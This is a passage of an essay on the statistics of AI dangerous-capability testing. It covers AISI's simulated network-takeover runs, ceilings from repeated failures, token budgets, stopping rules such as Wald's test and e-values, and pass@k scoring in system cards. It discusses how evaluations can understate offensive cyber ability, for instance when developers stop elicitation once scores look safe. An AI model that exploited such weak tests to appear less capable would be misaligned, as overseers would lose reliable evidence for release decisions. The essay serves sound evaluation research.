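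The April milestone has a similar weakness. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and Opus 4.6 finished none of 10, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.21). GPT-5.4 also finished none of its ten runs, and including it makes the comparison 3 of 10 against 0 of 20, which is significant (p = 0.03). Both comparisons are defensible, so an analyst who chose between them after seeing the results would have the freedom that Gelman and Loken warned about.

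The step counts are better evidence here because they record how far each run got, whereas a yes-or-no score treats a run that stalls at step 31 the same as one that stalls at step 2. Mythos Preview's average lead of 22 steps to 16 suggests that it was ahead throughout the attack and that its three successes were not due to luck at the end. The averages still need care because the steps form a chain, so a single hard step can hold up every run. A model that learned to pass that step might complete several more without being much better overall. AISI's chart helps by showing the best and worst runs as well as the average, but a formal test would need the result of every run.

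### What a row of failures rules out

When every run fails, the lower limit is zero and only the upper limit matters. A model with success rate *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate with 95% confidence, evaluators need enough failures to bring that probability down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it gives the 2.3% ceiling for 128 failed runs. It is inaccurate for very small samples. For five failed runs, it gives a ceiling of 60%, while the exact figure is 45%.

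| Consecutive failures | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

(The limit for ten failures is lower than the 31% given above for Opus 4.6 because this calculation puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper limit. That is reasonable when the claim is only that a rate lies below some ceiling.)

AISI gave four models that came before Mythos Preview (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex) only five runs each at the full computing budget. A model that could complete The Last Ones in one run out of ten would have a 59% chance of failing all five.

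The four models together provide somewhat stronger evidence. If each had a 10% success rate, the chance of 20 failures in 20 runs would be 12%. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed another 20 times, and no model before Mythos Preview averaged more than 16 steps, so Mythos Preview was probably a real advance. But five failures reveal very little about whether a particular earlier model could sometimes take over the network.

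Larger samples are often affordable. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 29 runs would cost about $4,900 and 299 runs about $50,000. Even $50,000 is not much to spend on a claim that could decide whether a company releases a model. A failing model might cost more, because it would keep working until its budget ran out. A team testing shortly before release may also not have time for hundreds of runs. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, according to Constantin.

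### Failure within a token budget

Even 299 failures would rule out a 1% success rate only under the conditions of the test. One of the most important conditions is the token budget. AISI stops a run on The Last Ones when the model has used 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), so a failed run means that the model did not finish within that budget. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, and expected it to do better with a larger budget.

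With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest of AISI's short tasks on every attempt but sometimes failed the sixth. AISI reports that without the cap, it solved the sixth every time too. AISI keeps the low cap on these tasks so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that the scores understate what the models can do. It also notes that newer models gain the most from extra tokens. A fixed budget therefore tends to understate the abilities of the newest models most, and these are the models being considered for release.

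Token budgets also limit which runs evaluators can combine. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. Evaluators can't count all the shorter runs as further failures at the larger budget, because some might have succeeded with ten times as many tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had no runs beyond 10 million tokens, so the results put no statistical upper bound on their success rate at 100 million. These older models would probably still have failed, but that judgment rests on their weak performance elsewhere.

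A rule-out claim should therefore state the token budget, as in "this model completes the network in less than 10% of runs of up to 100 million tokens". Readers can then judge whether an attacker would spend more. A criminal group might not, but a government could easily pay for a hundred times as many tokens.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy need the same qualification. AISI acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The ceiling on Sol's success rate also depends on how many times it tried. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that Sol failed every test but not how many it attempted. If Sol made twelve attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, the ceiling would be 22%, but with only five attempts it would be 45%.

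The number of runs matters much less for the comparison between the models. Against 12 successes in 12 runs, the difference would be significant even if Sol had failed just two out of two (p = 0.011), and three out of three would give a p-value of 0.002. A few runs are enough to establish a difference this large, but not the gap between the two Mythos checkpoints.

### The aborted run and the head start

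AISI left GPT-6 Astra's unfinished twelfth run out of the success rate. Counting it as a failure would not change the conclusion that the model succeeds more often than not. The lower limit of the exact interval is 72% for 11 successes in 11 runs and 62% for 11 in 12.

Leaving out aborted runs is safe when the fault has nothing to do with how the run was going. Thesis9 describes this fault as unrelated, but an unrelated fault can still introduce bias if it stops long runs more often. A two-day run has more time to hit a server failure than a five-hour one, and the longest runs may be those in which the model is struggling. If faults had ended four of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs and the other eight had succeeded, leaving out the four would have given 8 of 8, while counting them as failures would have given 8 of 12, with an interval from 35% to 90%. Evaluators can let readers judge by reporting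 how many runs they started, how many finished and why the others stopped.

The setup error is more serious because it also affected the successful runs. A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that AISI treated the test as one of assumed compromise, in which the attacker already has a foothold in the network. The lower limit of 74% therefore applies to an attack from inside. It could be much too high for an attack that starts outside, which is harder, and more runs with the same setup would only make the estimate for inside attacks more precise.

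The error does not affect the finding that the models could take over a hardened network from a foothold, and The Last Ones also starts with access to the network. But AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyberattacks, and one of OpenAI's criteria for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. An attack that begins with a foothold leaves out the initial break-in, so the runs do not test the whole criterion. The rating may well be right anyway, because real attackers can often get a foothold in other ways, such as by tricking an employee. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

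## Rules for deciding when to stop testing

The exact intervals for AISI's results assume that the number of runs did not depend on how the runs turned out. Testers often have good reasons to break that assumption, because runs cost money and more of them are a waste once the answer is clear. Whether early stopping does harm depends on the rule the testers follow and the claim they want to make.

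### Stopping at the first success

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of runs at a task. A team tests until the first success and reports one divided by the number of runs as the success rate. The first success falls on run *n* with probability 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, so the average reported rate is

Σ (1/*n*) × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ = (0.05/0.95) × ln(1/0.05) ≈ 15.8%

If teams stop at their first success and the true success rate is 5%, the rate they report is on average three times too high. One team in twenty succeeds on its first run and reports 100%, which adds five percentage points to the average. Teams that succeed on the second run report 50% and add another 2.4 points. Teams that need 60 or 80 runs can't offset this, because a reported rate can't fall below zero. The relative error is larger for rarer abilities. A true rate of 1% gives an average reported rate of 4.7%.

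A team can avoid the bias from stopping at the first success by treating the runs up to that point as a search, then estimating the success rate from a fixed number of new runs. Alternatively, it can plan to stop at a later success and adjust the estimate. For example, if it stops at the fifth success after n runs, 4/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the success rate. This correction is useless for a team that stops at the first success, because it gives 100% if the first run succeeded and 0% otherwise.

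Stopping at the first success does no harm when the claim is only that a model can do something. A model that has taken over a network once can take over that network, however many failures came first and whatever made the team stop. The only danger is a false success, which becomes more likely the longer the team keeps trying. The team should still report the number of runs, because it matters to an attacker whether success takes two attempts or 80.

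### Stopping when the score looks safe

A developer that wants a low score may stop its elicitation work as soon as the model scores well below a threshold.

A developer might set its threshold at a 20% success rate, test in batches of ten runs, up to three batches, and stop and pass the model as soon as the overall rate is 10% or lower. A model whose true rate is exactly 20% would pass 42% of the time. If the developer always completed 30 runs and checked the rate only at the end, the same model would score 10% or lower only 12% of the time. Most of the passes under the first rule come after the first batch, when one success or none in ten runs is enough to end the test.

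The problem is worse in real elicitation than in this example, because each round of work can also raise the model's true success rate. A developer with a 20% threshold would have stopped at GPT-4 Turbo's first score of 5% and missed the 71% that Project Naptime got from the same model.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk. By that definition, a developer that stops because the score is low has not finished the evaluation. The low score reflects the point at which the developer stopped trying, and it would have tried harder if the score had been higher.

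Stopping early is still reasonable when the safety margin is very large. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, doesn't need months of elicitation, and *Safety Cases* (2024) cites it as a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The paper notes that even for GPT-2, improvements made after release are hard to rule out, so an argument from inability needs a large safety margin to count as conservative. A developer could define "large" as bigger than any gain that elicitation has produced on comparable models. Otherwise, it should decide in advance how much elicitation to do and complete all of it, whatever the early scores.

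### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Another approach is to stop when the result is precise enough, whatever it is. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, AISI's tool for doing this. It addresses the common problem of running more tests than needed. For example, a benchmark may give the model ten runs at each of 200 tasks, although the average score stops changing long before the 2,000th run.

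After each batch of runs, optstop computes a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. The interval contains the true rate with a stated probability, 97% by default, given the data and a starting assumption called the prior. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a limit the evaluator sets. A limit of five percentage points means the estimate is precise to about 2.5 points either way.

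The tool applies this rule to single tasks and to groups of tasks, where a group is typically one model on one benchmark. When the interval for a task is narrow enough, the tool stops running the model on that task. When the interval for a group is narrow enough, it stops testing the group and skips any remaining tasks. The group calculation assumes that the tasks have different success rates drawn from a common distribution, so results from the other tasks help estimate the success rate of a task with few runs. If an interval stops shrinking before it reaches the limit, optstop can also end testing.

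A rule based on interval width can stop testing too early when a model keeps failing, because failures alone narrow the interval. In the simplest case, with one task and a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely, 68 straight failures shrink the 97% interval to five percentage points. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would produce such a streak about half the time. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. In the simple case, the team would then need about 350 straight failures, which the 1% model would produce only 3% of the time.

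Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three types of score (right or wrong, grades from 0 to 10, and continuous scores) with low, medium and high performance. The right-or-wrong tests used older OpenAI models on mathematics and general knowledge. The rest used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on writing tasks and capped the length of its answers to vary its performance. In each setting, Pilditch completed all of the roughly 2,000 planned runs and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. The scores at those points differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most.

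Those savings are large, but the low-success safeguard never switched on in any of the nine settings, because the lowest score was about 5%, well above the 1% trigger. An appendix reports a test of it on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, optstop continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%.

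For that experiment, however, Pilditch set the trigger at 10% instead of the default 1%. The estimate after 120 runs was 2.7%, which lies between the two. If optstop uses that estimate, the safeguard would have stayed off at the default setting, and testing would have ended at 120 runs. A team looking for a rare ability should probably raise the trigger, though this would require more runs.

Two other features limit the tool's use for rule-out claims. In simulations of right-or-wrong scores, the 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. To avoid numerical errors, the group calculation keeps every task's estimated rate at or above 0.25%, so it can't support a claim that a model succeeds less often than that. For long single tasks, the precision target is impractical. If a model succeeds in 30% of runs at a simulated network, a five-point interval takes about 1,600 runs,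 and AISI's simulated networks had ten or twelve runs.

### Wald's sequential test

A release decision usually depends on whether the success rate is above or below a threshold, and finding that out can take far fewer runs than estimating the rate precisely. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule for this among its six stopping rules for model evaluation. Its method adds results in batches of 100 and relies on a bell-curve approximation, which suits large benchmarks. An older method adds results one run at a time.

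The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control. After every run, the tester calculates how much better one of two hypotheses explains the results so far than the other. Suppose a developer would worry about a model that succeeds in 10% of runs but not about one that succeeds in 1%. The developer accepts a 5% risk of clearing the 10% model (a miss) and a 10% risk of flagging the 1% model (a false alarm).

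A failure has a probability of 0.99 under the 1% hypothesis and 0.90 under the 10% hypothesis, so each failure multiplies the odds in favor of 1% by 1.1. A success has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.10, so each success divides those odds by ten. The test starts at even odds and stops when they reach one of two boundaries:

- It clears the model when the odds in favor of 1% reach (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18.
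- It raises the alarm when the odds in favor of 10% reach (1 − 0.05)/0.10 = 9.5.

Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.1, so 31 straight failures bring it to about 19 (1.1³¹ ≈ 19), which is enough to clear the model. A success divides the ratio by 10, and it takes about 24 more failures to offset that (ln 10/ln 1.1 ≈ 24).

| Successes so far | Raise the alarm if failures number | Clear the model once failures reach |
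|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31 |
| 1 | 0 | 55 |
| 2 | 24 or fewer | 79 |
| 3 | 48 or fewer | 103 |

Wald set the test's boundaries so that the team can check the results constantly. Every sequence of results that ends in clearance is at least 18 times as likely under the 1% hypothesis as under the 10% hypothesis. If the true rate is 10%, the total probability of those sequences is therefore at most 1/18, however often the team looks. The exact miss rate is 5.0%. The false-alarm rate is about 4%, well below the permitted 10%, because a single success moves the odds so far that they usually overshoot the boundary.

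A conventional plan with the same two limits on error needs 46 runs and clears the model if it succeeds no more than once. Wald's test takes about 38 runs on average if the true rate is 1%, about 21 if it is 10%, and exactly 31 if the model never succeeds. Ten failures, the result AISI got for Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, would give odds of only 2.6 to 1 in favor of the 1% rate over the 10% rate.

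Some models have success rates between the two hypotheses, 1% and 10%. The test clears a model with a 4% success rate about half the time. Clearance therefore supports the claim that the rate is below 10%, but reporting it as evidence for 1% overstates the result. If 4% would be dangerous, the developer needs to replace the 10% hypothesis with a lower one, which requires many more runs.

Engineers already use the method for decisions in which one kind of error is worse than the other. In *Wald Sequential Probability Ratio Test for Space Object Conjunction Assessment*, Carpenter and Markley apply it to satellites that may be about to collide. The operator chooses acceptable rates of false alarms and missed detections, and updates the evidence as new tracking data arrive.

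### Ruling out a dangerous capability

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) applies these ideas to dangerous capability evaluations. It reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the model succeeds at least as often as a safety threshold, unless the developer collects enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. A small study therefore no longer helps a developer that wants to find the capability absent.

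They derive exact tests for a fixed number of runs, along with a version of Wald's test that needs up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is absent. In the example above, a model that never succeeds is cleared after 31 runs instead of 46, about a third fewer.

Their most troubling result, from applying the tests to published data, is that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims, meaning they had little chance of ruling the capability out even if it was absent. Ten runs have no power against a 10% threshold, because even ten failures can't rule out a success rate that high. Failing all 29 of 29 runs would rule it out, but a model with a harmless 1% success rate would fail all 29 only 75% of the time.

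Power also depends on the question, and a test too small to compare two models can still be large enough to set a useful upper limit on how often one model gives harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts that test for such answers. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, none of the eight sets has an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved the rate. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, has a 19% chance, and an adequate comparison would take about 3,700 prompts per model. But if 400 prompts are a fair sample and none of them gets a harmful answer, that is enough to put the model's rate below 0.75% at 95% confidence.

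Developers usually test for many capabilities, so Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for multiple comparisons. Suppose a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at its threshold, and the developer runs a separate test for each with a 5% risk of a miss. If the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one capability is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, which reduces it to 0.5% for each test. With a 10% threshold, the model would then have to fail 51 times in a row, instead of 29, for the developer to clear each capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a less strict alternative, the Simes correction.

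This is compatible with *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), although that paper recommends lenient corrections in studies of whether AI helps people do harm, because strict ones can hide real risks. The burden of proof differs. In an ordinary uplift study, the evaluator has to prove that the model helps, so a stricter standard makes real dangers easier to miss. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead require the developer to prove that the capability is absent, which means that a stricter standard makes it harder to claim that a model is safe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* shifts the burden in a similar way when a study finds no significant difference. It recommends an equivalence test, which has to show that any effect is smaller than a limit set in advance.

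### E-values and always-valid tests

Wald's test requires the team to continue until the test statistic reaches a boundary. But a project may run out of money or reach its release date first, and another laboratory may want to add its own runs later. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, describes a newer family of methods whose guarantees hold however often researchers look at the data and whenever they stop. Most of these methods use e-values.

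*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains e-values with a betting game. A statistician starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis, at odds that would make no profit on average if the hypothesis were true. If the statistician still makes a lot of money, the hypothesis is probably wrong. The e-value is the amount of money the statistician has accumulated, and a larger e-value is stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

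The hypothesis to bet against in a rule-out claim is that the model succeeds in at least 10% of runs. One suitable bet multiplies the money by 1.1 after a failure and by 0.1 after a success. If the true success rate is *p*, the average multiple is

1.1 × (1 − *p*) + 0.1 × *p* = 1.1 − *p*

On average, the bet breaks even at a rate of 10% and loses money at any higher rate. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the statistician plays or when they quit. A team can therefore reject the hypothesis when the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of error. With no successes, this takes 32 failures.

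These multiples are the same as the odds in Wald's test, but the team now has more freedom over when to stop. If the budget ends after 20 failures, the team can report an e-value of 6.7 as moderate evidence. A second team that later adds 12 failures can multiply its own e-value by the first team's and get 21. The first team doesn't have to say why it stopped, and the second can continue because the early result looked promising. With ordinary p-values, the same freedom produces the false positives from repeated looks.

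The freedom to stop at any time adds only three trials here. A fixed plan needs 29 straight failures to rule out a 10% success rate, and this bet needs 32. A bolder bet, which multiplies the money by 1.11 after each failure and loses all of it at the first success, also needs only 29. It suits a team that is confident the model can't do the task at all.

The team must choose each bet before it sees the run. If it tried several bets on the finished data and reported the most profitable one, the guarantee would no longer hold. It also has to count every run, and it should start again with $1 whenever it improves the elicitation, since money won against a badly prompted model isn't evidence about a well-prompted one. Chugg and colleagues add that losing money isn't in general evidence for the hypothesis, because the statistician may have bet badly. A low e-value in this game means the team has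 failed to rule the capability out, which is weaker than showing that the model has it.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to auditors who choose each test based on earlier results, as people searching for a model's weaknesses usually do. The method tests the hypothesis that the system has no failure modes against the hypothesis that the auditor will find some. An audit can end in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result. The inconclusive category is useful because, without it, a developer may be tempted to count an unfinished search as a pass.

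### Whether Bayesians can ignore the stopping rule

Suppose a team reports one success in ten runs, on the tenth run. If the team had planned ten runs, the exact 95% interval is 0.3% to 45%. If it had planned to stop at the first success, the interval is 0.3% to 34%. The same results give different upper limits because a confidence interval depends on what else could have happened under the plan, and a team that stops at the first success could never have recorded two.

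Many Bayesians find it absurd that a tester's private intention about when to stop should change what the data mean. A Bayesian analysis updates a prior according to how well each possible success rate predicts the observed results. One success and nine failures are the same evidence about the success rate under either stopping plan, so the same prior leads to the same conclusion.

Rouder (2014) defends this view in *Optional stopping*, a paper for psychologists. Rouder judges a Bayesian analysis by whether its stated odds match the true ones. Among all experiments that give odds of 3.5 to 1 in favor of a hypothesis, for example, the hypothesis should be true 3.5 times as often as its rival. Rouder simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with a real one. Among those with odds of about 3.5 to 1 against an effect, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6. When Rouder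 instead stopped each simulated experiment as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, with a maximum of 25 observations, the stated odds still matched the true ones.

*Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* makes the critics' argument that a researcher who stops at a convenient moment is more likely to get the evidence he or she wants. Rouder accepts this but thinks it irrelevant, because it describes how often a method gives some result when a particular hypothesis is true, whereas a Bayesian asks how probable the hypothesis is given the result.

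*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) argues that Rouder's result holds only for people who believe their priors. In Rouder's simulations, the true effects came from the same distribution that the analysis assumed. Most researchers use a default prior, chosen because it is convenient or has good mathematical properties. De Heide and Grünwald repeated the simulations with a popular default prior but held the true effect at one plausible value. The stated odds were somewhat off with a fixed sample size and much further off when the simulated researcher could stop early. Experiments that did stop early tended to exaggerate the evidence.

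The same thing happens with the model that succeeds in 5% of runs. Suppose the evaluator's prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After a fixed 20 runs, the Bayesian estimate averages 9.1%, which is already too high because the prior pulls it upwards. If the evaluator instead stops at the first success, which also takes 20 runs on average, the estimate averages 18.6%. Rouder could fairly answer that the estimates would be right on average across many models whose success rates were spread evenly. But that prior implies that half of all models succeed more than half the time, which hardly anyone who designs a very hard hacking task expects.

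Some default priors even depend on the stopping rule, so a Bayesian who uses them can't ignore it. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice for success rates, has one form when the number of runs is fixed and another when testing stops after a set number of successes. If the first success comes on the tenth run, the estimated success rate is 13.6% with the first form and 9.5% with the second. De Heide and Grünwald also asked several Bayesians who use Jeffreys' prior whether they would accept a small bet that is favorable under that prior. Most refused, which suggests that the prior doesn't describe their beliefs.

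The dispute bears on optstop because Pilditch justifies stopping early partly by the principle that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule. He concedes that the principle does not strictly apply to the calculation for single tasks, whose prior depends on the data, but argues that this prior has little influence by the time testing stops. The group calculation has a fixed prior centred on a 50% success rate. Under this prior, a typical task has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a success rate below 1%. That may be reasonable for a general knowledge benchmark, but for a task designed to be just beyond current models, it is the kind of prior that de Heide and Grünwald warn about. Evaluators can change the prior and should do so when testing for dangerous capabilities.

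The two sides hardly disagree on the mathematics. De Heide and Grünwald accept Rouder's result for sincere priors, and Rouder accepts that the odds mean little when both hypotheses are badly wrong. Their dispute is over which question matters. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025) places people who audit AI systems closer to the tradition that judges a method by how often it misleads. That seems right for a release decision, because a regulator considering one model wants to know how often the developer's procedure would clear a model as dangerous as that one might be, and an average over a prior that nobody believes doesn't provide that information.

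Rouder would have an evaluator report the data, the hypotheses compared and how far the results should shift the odds between them. In Rouder's view, readers don't need the stopping rule to interpret the result, although researchers might state it before they collect data. De Heide and Grünwald would also require anyone using a default prior to state the stopping rule, explain why the prior suits that rule, and check how the conclusion changes under other priors and at particular plausible success rates. An evaluator can satisfy both, and most other statisticians, by publishing the outcome of every run in order, with a sentence on why testing stopped.

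## Repeated attempts and best-of-n scores

Developers usually don't publish the outcome of every run. A system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests, tends to give one score per benchmark. That score often reflects only whether the model succeeded at least once on each task.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which rises quickly with *k*.

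| Success rate per attempt | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |

The same model could therefore appear in a headline with a success rate of 5%, 40% or 79%.

### How developers count attempts

In 2025 the large developers mostly counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of several attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports pass@30 results, with the model solving 12 of 15 challenges that involved attacking web applications and 2 of 4 that involved several machines on a network. Anthropic used pass@30 again in its November 2025 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5. Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge, in its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI allowed 12 in its 2025 card for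 Deep Research.

A pass@30 score is more informative about the challenges a model fails than about those it solves. If a model fails all 30 attempts at a challenge, its success rate on that challenge is probably below 10% (at 95% confidence). But if it succeeds in only 2.3% of attempts, the challenge still has an even chance of counting as solved, and the score would not distinguish it from one the model solves every time.

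Practice in 2026 is more mixed, even within one document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses at least three scoring methods. One is for ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get towards exploiting each of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The model gets five attempts per flaw and earns full credit if it runs its own code in any of them. Otherwise, its score is the share of 16 signs of progress that it showed in at least one attempt. If one attempt shows four of the signs and another shows three different ones, the model gets credit for seven, more than it achieved in any single attempt.

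Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench doesn't mean that its attempts always succeed. A model that succeeded in 56% of attempts at each flaw would have about an even chance of the same score.

OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4 scores for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. For Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's own systems, it reports that Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one, but not how many attempts each model had per target. If Astra had ten attempts per target, its average success rate per attempt could be as low as 4.5%.

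Anthropic has also used single attempts. According to the reference page *CyberGym*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% on the CyberGym benchmark, with one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks. Each task is to reproduce a known flaw in open-source software. With that many tasks, one attempt at each is enough to estimate the average success rate to within about two percentage points, if the tasks are independent.

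The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model succeeded at least once on nine of the ten long simulated attacks in CyScenarioBench, and in 59% of attempts on average.

| Source | Evaluation | Attempts per task | Does one success count as solved? | Per-attempt rate given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Hacking challenges | 30 | Yes | No |
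| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Hacking challenges | 5 to 30 | Yes | No |
| *CyberGym*, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | CyberGym | 1 | Only one attempt | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | ExploitBench | 5 | Yes, if the model runs its own code | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SRE-Bench | 1 and 4 | Yes, at pass@4 | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Sandbox Bench | Not stated | Not stated | No |
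| Irregular, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | CyScenarioBench | Not stated | Both measures given | Yes |

The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement looks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of Irregular's ten scenarios at least once and Astra solved nine, an increase of 50%. But Astra's average success rate was more than double Sol's 27%. Much of Astra's improvement was in solving scenarios more reliably, which the count of scenarios solved at least once doesn't measure.

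Readers also need to know the number of attempts to interpret a trend. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that success on hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. If those are single-attempt scores, the success rate per attempt nearly tripled. If they are pass@12 scores on equally hard challenges, the rate per attempt rose more than fourfold, from 2.6% to 11%.

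### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

Putting the observed success rate into the formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is too low on average. For example, 3 successes in 10 runs give a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Because this is already close to 100%, one more success by chance would raise the estimate less than one fewer would lower it.

Chen and colleagues (2021) gave an unbiased alternative in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model. For *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate is

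1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

If *k* of the completed runs are drawn at random without replacement, there are C(*n*, *k*) possible draws, of which C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures. With 3 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 5, 21 of the 252 possible draws contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate per attempt is 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a pass@5 from 29% to more than 99%.

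The estimate is also crude when *k* is close to *n*. If 3 of 10 runs succeed, any eight of them must include a success, so the estimated pass@8 is 100%, although a model with a 10% success rate could have produced the same results. When *n* equals *k*, for example when a developer makes exactly 30 attempts to measure pass@30, each task can only score 0% or 100%. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for values of *k* up to 100.

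If a developer publishes the number of successes and attempts for each task, readers can estimate pass@k for any *k* up to the number of attempts. They can't recover pass@1 or pass@5 when the developer reports only that a model solved a challenge within 30 attempts.

### Why an average success rate is not enough

Calculating pass@k from a model's average success rate across a benchmark gives the right answer only if every task is equally hard for the model.

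Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts on average across ten tasks. If its success rate is 10% on every task, its pass@10 is 65%. If it always solves one task and never solves the other nine, its pass@10 is 10%, because retries don't help with tasks it can't do. When tasks differ in difficulty, calculating pass@k from the average success rate always overestimates it. Evaluators should therefore estimate pass@k for each task separately and average the results.

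Predicting a best-of-n score from the first-attempt rate can produce a large error when tasks differ in difficulty. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the 262 tasks in SRE-Bench on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If the tasks had been equally hard, the first-attempt rate would have implied 96.2% within four attempts, leaving about 10 tasks unsolved instead of the actual 82 or so.

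Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Its lead over Sol was about the same on both measures, at 32 and 31 percentage points, but retries removed 93% of Astra's first-attempt failures and only 29% of Sol's. Most of Astra's first-attempt failures were on tasks it could solve, while most of Sol's were on tasks it could solve rarely or not at all.

The 262 tasks are based on only 19 programs, so they are less varied than their number suggests. A model that can't analyse one program may fail every task based on it, so the results for individual tasks are not independent evidence about how the model would do on new programs.

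### When an attacker can keep trying

The case for counting any success is that an attacker may need only one. A criminal who wants to break into a server can run a model 30 times, discard 29 failures and use the one attack that works. Pass@30 measures the threat from that attacker better than the average success rate does.

OpenAI applies the same reasoning to the safeguards that stop users from getting harmful help. In one of its tests with simulated attackers, a model counts as robust only if it gives no unsafe assistance in any of *n* attacks. If a model resists 99% of attacks and the attacks are independent, it has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

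The argument depends on attempts being cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. An attacker could therefore buy about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. If DeepSeek's model succeeded in 3% of attempts, it would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 attempts. In AISI's tests, however, it made much less progress than Opus on a network called The Last Ones, and more attempts would not help if it had no chance of finishing.

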